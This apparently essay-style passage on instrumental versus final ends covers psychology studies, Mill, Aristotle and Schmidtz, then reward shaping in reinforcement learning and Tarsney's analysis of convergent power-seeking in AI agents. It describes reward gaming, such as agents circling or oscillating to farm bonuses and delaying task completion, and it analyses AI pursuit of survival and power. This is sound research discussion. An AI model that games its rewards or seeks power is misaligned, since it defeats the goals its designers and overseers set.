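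Fusion can make a bad means feel like a good one. Fishbach and Woolley mention gamblers, for whom the excitement of winning has spread to pulling the lever. Fusion can also weaken. In an experiment by Lepper, Greene and Nisbett, children who liked drawing received a "Good Player Award" for it, and later drew less when they no longer expected an award. The award apparently made drawing, which they had first done for its own sake, feel like a means. But such effects may not last. Fishbach and Woolley cite work by Goswami and Urminsky in which people's effort fell only briefly after a bonus.

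People seem to keep New Year's resolutions less well when the activity feels like a mere means. For *Adherence to Personal Resolutions Across Time, Culture, and Goal Domains* (2025), Woolley, Giurge and Fishbach surveyed 2,000 American adults who had made a resolution. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated their resolutions higher for importance and usefulness (6.27 on average) than for enjoyment and interest (5.41). But in each of three later surveys, enjoyment predicted how well they said they had kept the resolution, and importance did not. The effect was modest, with standardised coefficients of 0.22, 0.10 and 0.08, and only 577 people completed all four surveys.

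The same pattern appeared among 267 adults in China one month after the Chinese New Year and among 439 American adults who wanted to walk more. The Americans whose enjoyment was one standard deviation above average walked about 1,250 more steps a day. They reported their enjoyment and their steps for the previous two weeks at the same time, so walking more may have made them enjoy it rather than the other way round. An experiment with a health app gives better evidence about causes. People asked to focus on intrinsic reasons for using the app used it more over the next 24 hours than people who focused on extrinsic ones, though the effect was smaller than the researchers had expected.

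Enjoyment can therefore affect derived strength in Ana's case. Suppose she needs £300 for a longer trip and can take ten weekly shifts at either a warehouse or a café. The warehouse pays £50 a shift, but she would hate it and probably give up after three. The café pays £40, and she would probably stay for all ten. She could therefore expect to earn £150 at the warehouse and £400 at the café, so the café is the better means even if she gives no weight to enjoying herself.

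### What the experiments leave open

The experiments show that points, deadlines and the timing of a payment all affect how much people want to do something, even when the eventual benefit is the same or nearly so. A strong desire for a means is therefore poor evidence that the means is worth much.

The two experiments don't show that a rational agent must prefer a final end to an equally strong instrumental one. In the urgency experiment, both options were ways of earning money, so participants were choosing between two means. In the ice cream experiment, both tasks led to ice cream, with or without points. The researchers could tell that something had gone wrong because one option paid less in the first experiment, and the points didn't change what the students would eat in the second. Neither is true of Ana's choice.

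Even if an experiment matched her case exactly and most participants chose the music, the rest might still be rational. To show that they were mistaken, the researchers would need a standard that indifference violates.

Someone who knows that points and deadlines tempt her might still give less weight to a means that comes with either. But those of Wu's participants who didn't plan ahead would have needed to give such a means more weight.

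### Error or a change of ends

People sometimes keep wanting a means after its purpose has gone because they have come to want it for its own sake. In *Utilitarianism*, Mill gives the example of money, which people first want only for what it will buy. Through long association, they may come to care more about having it than about spending it. Mill thinks it has then become part of their happiness instead of a means to it. He similarly explains that people may first value virtue because it leads to pleasure and protects them from pain, and later value it as a good in itself.

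So a want that begins as instrumental need not be a mistake when it is later held for its own sake. Mill welcomes a love of virtue more than a love of money, because the first makes people useful to others and the second can make them harmful. But this is a judgement about the new ends, and people may be coherent in pursuing either.

The psychologist Gordon Allport named this process in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937). A motive is functionally autonomous if it grew out of an earlier motive but no longer depends on it. One of Allport's examples is a former sailor who went to sea to earn a living. He is now a wealthy banker but still longs for the sea. Another is a workman who still does every job carefully, although neither his income nor anyone's praise depends on it any longer.

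A functionally autonomous motive isn't necessarily a new final end, since habits and addictions can also outlast their original purpose. Allport later distinguished motives that merely persist, such as routines, from those that have become part of a person's sense of self. The sailor's longing seems to be the second kind. A retired man who still wakes at six and reaches for his work phone may only be acting out of habit.

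Suppose a man takes up ballet to impress his partner and comes to love it. His partner then leaves him, and he keeps going to classes. An observer who knew only how it started might think he had failed to update his plans, like the man who still wanted to go to CoffeeWorld. Several signs would help to tell the two apart:

| | Leftover means | New final end |
|---|---|---|
| He thinks about the fact that his partner has gone | He loses interest, perhaps with relief | He still wants to dance |
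| A friend suggests an easier way to impress someone | He would happily switch | He might take the advice but would keep dancing |
| What he pays attention to in class | How he will look to his partner | The music and the steps, including those nobody will see |
| A class goes well | He is pleased only if it could help him impress someone | He is pleased anyway |

These signs are inconclusive for the same reasons the sorting tests were. Someone acting from habit may continue after thinking about it, but he is less likely to care how well he does the activity or to be glad he did it. A fused activity can also feel like an end while it still depends on its goal. According to *The impact of enterprise digital transformation on employees’ intrinsic motivation*, fusion affects how people see an activity only while the goal is active. If the man's pleasure in dancing faded within weeks of the separation,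 it probably came from hoping to impress his partner.

He can also have a new end and still make an error. Suppose the classes were worth 8 to him as a way of impressing his partner, and he has come to love them for their own sake, which is worth another 6. They were worth 14 while the relationship lasted, but now they are worth only 6. If he still turns down an evening worth 10 because he thinks of ballet as worth 14, he is counting a purpose that no longer exists.

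Such changes make the priority thesis harder to apply. If the man loved ballet even slightly, he would no longer be required to prefer an equally strong final end. People usually come to love things gradually, so there may be no particular day on which the requirement ended.

### A short checking procedure

Ana doesn't need to review every instrumental end all the time. She has good reason to review one when:

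- she learns something about the end, for example that her sister has moved or has already bought the ticket;
- the means has become more expensive, or has started to interfere with something else she cares about;
- its pull has grown although its use has not, as when she is close to a round number of points or has just been given a deadline;
- she is about to make a commitment that would be hard to reverse, such as choosing a career.

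She can then check the end in five steps:

1. She names the final end that the means is supposed to serve, and asks whether she still wants it and whether it is already secure.
2. She asks whether the action she is considering would make that end more likely. The man with the miserable job checked only that it would bring him money, when he needed to check whether it would make him happy.
3. If the chain is long, she starts with the link that has most probably changed. For the shift, this may be whether the visit still depends on her wage, which she can find out with a phone call.
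4. She works out the derived strength again, including any harm to her other final ends.
5. If the means no longer serves its purpose but she still wants it, she looks for signs that she now wants it for its own sake. If she finds them, she counts only that part of its strength. Otherwise she lets it go.

Checking takes time and effort. Suppose Ana remembers the shift as worth 12, against 10 for the music, but there is a 0.05 chance that her sister has already bought the ticket, which would make the shift worth nothing. If she goes to work without checking, the expected value is 11.4 (0.95 × 12). If she calls her sister first, she can play music if the ticket has been bought, and the expected value is 11.9 (0.95 × 12 + 0.05 × 10). The call is therefore worth making if she values the time and effort it takes at less than 0.5, but spending half the evening going through her finances would not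 be worthwhile.

Now suppose that she remembers the shift as worth 10, the same as the music. If the only risk is that the shift no longer serves its purpose, it is worth 9.5, and she should play music without ringing to check. Her choice fits the priority thesis, but she prefers the music only because the figure she remembered left out that risk. The figure could also be too low. If the shift is equally likely to be worth 6 or 14, the options are still tied, but checking would let her choose the better one in each case, for an average of 12. So a tie between a final end and a stored instrumental end can be a good reason to check, as long as the trouble of checking subtracts less than 2 from that average.

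## Agents guided mainly by instrumental ends

Ana has to start from a final end to check an instrumental one. Yet she spends most of an ordinary week earning, saving, cooking and answering messages, and rarely thinks about what these activities are for. Perhaps an agent could live like this without any final ends. The priority thesis would never apply to such an agent, because she would have no final end to compare with her instrumental ones.

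### Aristotle's regress argument

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that we can't choose everything for the sake of something else, because the process would go on to infinity and our desire would be "empty and vain". Ana wants the wage so she can pay the fare, and she wants to pay the fare so she can make the visit. If she wanted the visit only for some further thing, and that thing for another, and so on without end, nothing would make the wage worth having.

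A chain of means without a final end could also stop. A man might keep saving for a boat after losing all interest in sailing. People do have leftover wants like this, and someone could conceivably have no others. So the argument shows at most that the wants of an agent with only instrumental ends would have no derived strength, however strongly she felt them. It doesn't show that such an agent is impossible.

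The chain could also be circular, like that of the farmer who wants health only to tend the fields and wants to tend the fields only to stay healthy. His wants had a derived strength of 0 because each only partly secured the other. If health instead raised his chance of tending the fields from 0 to 1, and tending them did the same for his health, the two strengths would have to be equal under the formula, but both could be 0, 10 or 1,000. Nothing about the farmer could make 10 the right figure rather than 1,000.

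An endless chain gives similar results. If each item raises the chance of the next by 0.9, the first has 0.9 times the strength of the second, 0.81 times the strength of the third, and about 0.005 times the strength of the item fifty links along. So if nothing in the chain has a strength above 100, the first item can't have a strength above about 0.5, and this limit approaches 0 as we look further along the chain. The first item could keep a strength of 10 only if the strengths grew without limit, to 11.1, 12.3, 13.7 and so on. Each strength would then depend on a larger one further along, and no item would have any strength of its own.

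The arithmetic therefore supports Aristotle only when the links are uncertain and the strengths have a limit. Otherwise, he needs the further premise that derived strength has to come from something that isn't derived. This is very plausible, since a strength that came from nowhere would not be derived.

The argument doesn't show that all chains lead to the same final end. Ana's wage is ultimately for her sister and her guitar practice is for music, and neither chain is empty. Aristotle allows that there may be several final ends, in which case he is looking for the most final of them. An agent also doesn't need many final ends. A woman who works and plans for fifty-one weeks a year so that she can sail for one is guided mainly by instrumental ends, but her work has a point as long as she wants the sailing for its own sake.

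### Why final ends are useful

The woman's year also suggests a benefit of having final ends. Without the sailing, she would have nothing to plan for. In *On the Usefulness of Final Ends*, Frankfurt (2009) starts from the familiar idea that a means is valuable because of an end outside it, which may itself be only a means to another end. He argues that final ends are useful too, because they give us worthwhile things to do.

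This benefit comes largely from pursuing an end rather than achieving it, so it can be greatest for ends that are not the most valuable to achieve. In *Choosing Ends*, Schmidtz quotes Frankfurt's case of a person who could do a great deal of good just by pressing a button. If this person did nothing else that mattered, Frankfurt thinks, the life would have less meaning than one spent on a lesser goal that called for many different and demanding tasks. People who build model ships want the finished ship to be beautiful, but they would lose interest if it took only a moment to assemble.

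Music gives Ana's life meaning because she has it as an end, and she will still have that end tomorrow if she works tonight. This doesn't mean she should play tonight, though a defender of the priority thesis might conclude that she should. The shift also belongs to a worthwhile project, since she is working it for her sister. If one more evening of neglect would make her lose interest in music altogether, that is a further reason not to work, and she should count it when judging how strong the case for the shift is.

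If it is useful to have final ends, people may be able to choose them for good reasons. Bertrand Russell denied this, holding that reason concerns only the choice of means. Schmidtz replies with the story of Kate, a teenager who has no idea what she wants to do with her life but wants to do something. She decides to become a surgeon, and in time comes to care about surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her earlier aim of settling on a career a maieutic end, after the Greek word for midwifery, meaning an end that a person achieves by coming to have other ends.

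Kate can also compare the ends she might adopt. Any career would satisfy her wish to settle on one, but some would give her more to live for. She enjoys jazz guitar, but her friends find her playing intolerable, so it would never make her feel competent. A more important cause isn't always a better choice, because someone might feel overwhelmed by trying to end world hunger and find more to live for in coaching a children's football team.

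Sometimes Kate will find no decisive reason for one career over another. Schmidtz thinks she should then pick one and hope to grow into it, just as a man who can't decide between several cars should eventually buy one. At some point staying undecided is worse than choosing. The same goes for Ana when the music and the shift tie. She may do either, and either is better than spending the evening looking for a difference.

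### Whether this makes final ends instrumental

Schmidtz argues that a person's reason for *choosing* an end can differ from her reason for *pursuing* it. He uses this distinction to answer the objection that if Kate took up surgery in order to have something to pursue, surgery is only a means to that. For example, a student may cultivate a love of writing because it will help him get a job at a research university. If he does come to love writing, he will write for that reason, and he may well go on writing after he retires.

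Kate's two aims are also not related as means and end. If she became a surgeon only for prestige and then stopped caring about prestige, she would lose her reason to operate. But her teenage aim of settling on a career disappears once she has settled on one, and she still has a reason to operate.

Schmidtz accepts that Kate still cares about having a career, but he distinguishes what a person values from what she is pursuing. A driver always values her car, but she pursues it only if she parks it on a hill and the brake fails. Likewise, Kate can value having a career without performing each operation in order to have one.

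This reply doesn't cover the broader aim of finding things to live for, which nobody achieves once and for all, so Kate might still be acting for the sake of that aim. To show that she need not be, Schmidtz imagines that her husband dies in a car accident. If she had been devoted to him only as a means of having someone to live for, she should now give up her devotion and look for a replacement. But she can't, because she came to love him in particular.

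It is reasonable to count Kate's devotion as a final end because she would not want to be free of her love for her husband. Her inability to let go isn't quite enough to show this, since leftover means can be hard to let go of too. The man who keeps saving for a boat may also find it hard to stop, but he would probably be glad to be free of the habit once he noticed it. The case is weaker for a hobby that someone would happily swap for any other, and there the objection may be right.

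Schmidtz also describes a circle in which every end has a justification. Kate needs to survive to pursue her final ends. She has reason to adopt final ends because they give her something to live for, which helps her survive. Schmidtz calls the circle non-vicious because its links are factual claims about what helps people do what.

Unlike the farmer's circle, this one contains ends that Kate pursues for their own sake. If her desire to practise surgery has strength 30, her desire to survive can derive strength from it. The circle explains why it was reasonable for her to adopt surgery as an end, but it isn't the source of that desire's strength. So it doesn't show that she could manage with instrumental ends alone.

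According to Frankfurt, a person cannot ask what her final ends should be unless she already cares about something. Schmidtz accepts a version of this but compares the initial concern to a launching pad, which a rocket leaves behind. A person might begin with only an instinct to survive or a dislike of boredom, and later have better reasons for staying alive.

### Reward and value

Schmidtz contrasts Kate with *Homo economicus*, the person assumed in economic models, who never has to settle on ends because the economist stipulates them. Designers do something similar in reinforcement learning, where a software agent tries out actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. The designer decides what earns reward, and everything else matters only for the reward it leads to.

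Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, gives the standard definitions. An agent moves between states by taking actions, and each action has a certain probability of leading to each state. A policy specifies which action to take in every state. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from then on:

V(s) = the expected value of R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

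R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and a lower γ gives later rewards less weight. The value of taking action a in state s has two parts:

Q(s, a) = the expected value of R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)

The first part is the reward for the step itself, which corresponds to the strength of a final end that the action serves directly. The second is the discounted value of the next state, s′, which corresponds to derived strength. An action can have both, as a mixed end does. The comparison applies only to how the numbers combine, because an agent trained with rewards need not want reward the way Ana wants music.

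Suppose one action earns a reward of 10 at once. Another earns nothing itself but leads to a state from which the agent has a 0.5 chance of a reward of 20. If γ is 1, both actions have a Q of 10. The best policy is to choose an action with the highest Q, so the agent can choose either. A programmer can make it choose at random or take the first action on the list, and its average reward will be the same.

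If γ is 0.8, the second action is worth only 8, so the agent should take the first. This is a preference for earlier rewards, not direct ones. Raising the later reward to 25 makes the options tie again (0.8 × 0.5 × 25 = 10). If γ were 0, the agent would consider only the immediate reward and never prepare for anything, much as Ana would if she gave lexical priority to direct satisfaction.

So an agent can keep ends and means completely separate, and choose consistently between them, without giving either kind priority. It doesn't follow that Ana may be indifferent, because researchers defined the best policy by its total reward.

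### The bicycle that went in circles

If an agent receives reward only when it reaches a distant goal, it may take a very long time to find the goal by chance. Designers therefore often add bonuses for progress, a practice called reward shaping. The bonuses reward a means as if it were a minor final end, so the agent may learn to collect them without reaching the goal.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and drive it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but didn't punish it for driving away. It learned to drive in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it earned rewards on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

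Klassen shows the problem with a simpler bicycle, which has to pass through four positions in a row and then reach the goal. Each move between neighbouring positions has a reward of -1, and the last move, into the goal, has a reward of 100. The designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move forward from one position to the next. To repair the scheme, the designer can also subtract 3 for every move back.

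| | No bonus | Bonus for moving forward | Bonus forward, equal penalty back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One move forward and one back | −2 | 1 | −2 |

The agent loses 2 each time it goes back and forth without the bonus. With the bonus, it gains 1 each time, so if it goes back and forth a thousand times before heading for the goal, its total is 1,106 instead of 106. The penalty removes this gain, so the agent again loses 2 each time.

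### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved a general version of this repair. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which usually reflects how close the state is to the goal. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the bonus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of its ordinary reward. A policy is then best with the bonuses if and only if it was best without them. In Klassen's example, γ is 1 and the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9.

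The bonuses don't affect the choice of route because almost everything in them cancels. Each bonus is γ times the potential of the next state, minus the potential of the current one. Suppose γ is 0.9, and the agent starts in a state with a potential of 2 and passes through states with potentials of 5 and 8 before it reaches the goal, which has a potential of 0. After discounting, the three bonuses are 2.5, 1.98 and −6.48, which add up to −2. This total is the negative of the starting state's potential, so it is the same for every route from that state to the goal.

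1. The first step earns a bonus of 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5.
2. The second earns 0.9 × 8 − 5 = 2.2. Since it comes one step later, it counts as 0.9 × 2.2 = 1.98.
3. The third earns 0.9 × 0 − 8 = −8, which counts as 0.81 × −8 = −6.48.

The total is 2.5 + 1.98 − 6.48 = −2. The potentials of the middle states cancel, leaving only minus the potential of the starting state. For example, the state with potential 5 adds 4.5 in the first step and subtracts 4.5 in the second. If the agent found a shortcut from the first state to the third, the bonuses would be 5.2 and −8, and the total would again be 5.2 − 0.9 × 8 = −2. Every route to the goal gets the same total, so the bonuses can't make one route better than another.

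The same is true of single choices. The bonuses lower the value of every action in a state s by the same amount, Φ(s). If two actions were worth 10 each and the state has a potential of 4, they are now worth 6 each. The actions are still tied, so bonuses of this form can never give a means priority over an equally valuable direct reward.

We can think of such a bonus as an advance on later reward. An agent that reaches a promising state gets some of that state's value early, and the state is then worth that much less. If the potentials equaled the true values under the best policy, the agent would receive everything in advance and every state would have a remaining value of 0. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) showed that an agent that receives the bonuses learns in the same way as one that receives none but starts with the potentials as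 its first estimates of value. The bonuses therefore work like a first guess about how useful each means is.

Klassen describes an experiment by Ng and colleagues in which an agent had to collect four flags in order and then go to the goal. If going directly to the goal would take about 40 steps, their formula gives a potential of −36 before the first flag, and each flag raises it by 8. A designer can therefore reward each flag without making the flags worth collecting for their own sake.

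Ng and colleagues also proved that the form is necessary when the designer knows nothing more about the task. Any other change to the original rewards, apart from a positive linear transformation, may then make a worse policy score best. Some other bonuses are harmless, such as a one-off bonus on a path that the agent must take anyway, but the designer would have to know that the agent must take it.

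### Using the theorem since 1999

Later researchers clarified when the guarantee holds. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) reports two of their results. In 2017, Grześ showed that in tasks that end, every final state must have a potential of 0. Suppose γ is 1, and an agent can end either at the goal, for a reward of 10, or in a ditch, for a reward of 0. If the designer gave the ditch a potential of 15 and the goal a potential of 0, the agent would do better to end in the ditch. Devlin and Kudenko had shown in 2012 that the guarantee also holds if the potentials change during training, so designers can improve their estimates as they go. But according to Bahrpeyma's *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), nobody has yet worked out how the speed of such changes affects the stability of learning.

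A bonus can also leave the best policy unchanged and still make it harder to learn. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents to cross small grids while seeing only nearby squares. Some grids had a line of lava with one gap, and stepping into the lava ended the attempt. With a potential based on the shortest open path to the goal, agents learned to get past the lava faster than without bonuses. With a potential based on straight-line distance, they learned no faster and died in the lava more than twice as often early in training.

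These deaths result from the rule that final states have a potential of 0. Halfway to the goal, a step into the lava earned a bonus of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. The bonuses cancel over a whole attempt, so falling into the lava is never the best policy. But the larger immediate bonus can mislead an agent that hasn't yet learned the consequences of its actions. People make a similar mistake when a means has more felt strength than derived strength.

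Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried a bonus that rewarded progress but never penalised retreat, as in the first bicycle experiments. None of the 20 agents that received it learned the task. They calculated that moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares would earn about as much as reaching the goal.

Designers now also use bonuses to train language models on long tasks, often without the guarantee. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) does this for tasks on websites, where nobody knows the right potentials. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) examines bonuses that language models design, which also lack the guarantee. Giving a bonus only once per milestone prevents the agent from collecting it repeatedly, but can still change which course of action scores best. Giving a bonus at every step can be worse, because the agent may score higher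 by delaying the end of the task.

*Tev* (2026) deliberately gives up the guarantee. Its scoring rewards partial progress so that an agent can learn from tasks it never completes, but any successful attempt still scores more than any failed one. The scoring therefore favours success when outcomes are certain, but not always when they are uncertain. Suppose a successful attempt scores 1 and a failed one scores the fraction of the work completed. A strategy that succeeds half the time and otherwise achieves nothing averages 0.5, while one that never succeeds but always completes 0.8 of the work scores 0.8. This may be the right result if partial work is useful in itself, but if it matters only as a step towards success, the scoring treats a means as an end.

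### Goals that are useful for almost anything

In reinforcement learning, the designer knows what earns reward. Researchers who worry about advanced AI often argue that we can predict some of what an agent will do even without knowing its final ends, because some goals are useful for almost any final end. Nick Bostrom calls these convergent instrumental goals. Survival, information, money and computing power are common examples, and many researchers group them together as forms of power.

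Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes this idea precise by imagining an agent that always maximises expected utility but whose final goals are random. The process that assigns these goals doesn't favour any outcome over another in advance or exclude any range of goals, and it almost never produces an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. When two options are equally good, the agent picks one at random. Tarsney defines power as the range of lotteries (sets of outcomes with their probabilities) that the agent can bring about.

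A goal can then be convergent in three senses. It is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the option that ranks higher by that goal as the one that ranks lower. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked option, and absolutely convergent if the agent is almost certain to. These definitions must hold for every random process that meets the conditions. Tarsney's results depend on what counts as more power:

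| One option gives more power if | Strongest result |
|---|---|
| it allows every lottery the other allows, and more | Strictly convergent |
| it extends what the other allows in every direction | Absolutely convergent |
| it allows more once we swap some outcomes for others | Weakly convergent |
| it extends the other in every direction once we swap some outcomes | Strictly convergent |

How agents break ties affects the first result. Suppose agents can take either a concert ticket or a voucher that they can exchange for the concert or a film. The voucher gives them more power. If 30% of agents prefer the film, they will all take the voucher. The other 70% can get what they want either way, so if they choose at random, half of them will take the voucher, which makes 65% in total. If they all chose the ticket instead, only 30% of agents would take the voucher. In this example, most agents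 choose power only because many who gain nothing from it choose at random.

The second result doesn't depend on ties, because every agent that prefers some outcomes to others gets something better from the extra power. Tarsney suggests that survival usually gives an agent more power in this sense, since a surviving agent could still choose to do nothing, which is all a destroyed agent can do. Money and computing power may also increase its power, if they help with every goal. Free information never reduces an agent's options, because the agent can always ignore it.

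The philosopher Dmitri Gallow objects that if we define power as something that can only help, it is trivial that agents will want it. Tarsney accepts that the first two results are elementary but points out that they also concern risk. If more power would strictly improve an agent's prospects, the agent will accept some chance of a bad outcome to get it.

The bigger limitation is that most real choices involve giving something up, so one option will rarely give more power than another in the first or second sense. The third and fourth senses rank more pairs of options but still leave many unranked. Tarsney proves that no way of ranking every pair is even weakly convergent. To adapt the proof, suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The other lets the agent raise the chance of any one outcome to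 1/2 and leaves the rest at 1/6 each. If the agent values one outcome at 0 and the others at 1, the first option is worth 1 and the second 5/6. If it values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0, the first is worth 1/3 and the second 1/2. Without knowing which sort of agent is more common, we can't predict which option a random agent will choose.

Tarsney thinks the prediction is more useful for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty. Most agents would find such power attractive unless they already had very good prospects or would have to sacrifice a lot to get it. The prediction is less useful in a world where many agents limit each other's power. Tarsney also leaves open whether real AI systems will have anything like random goals, since their designers may succeed in giving them good goals or an aversion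 to seeking power.

Even where convergence holds, it concerns how many agents would choose something, not how much it is worth to them. Suppose a little extra money would improve everyone's prospects from 10 to 10.1. Everyone would take it if it were free, so it would be absolutely convergent. But nobody would accept a 1% chance of ending up with nothing to get it, since 0.99 × 10.1 is slightly less than 10. By contrast, few people need insulin, but to those who do it may be worth more than almost anything else.

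A widely shared instrumental goal therefore has no priority of its own. Ana's wage has strength 10 because of the visit, no matter how many other people want money. Absolute power is the most useful means an agent could have, but it can't be worth more than the best outcome the agent could use it to achieve. An agent choosing between absolute power and a guarantee of that outcome would find them equally good, and on Tarsney's assumptions would pick at random.
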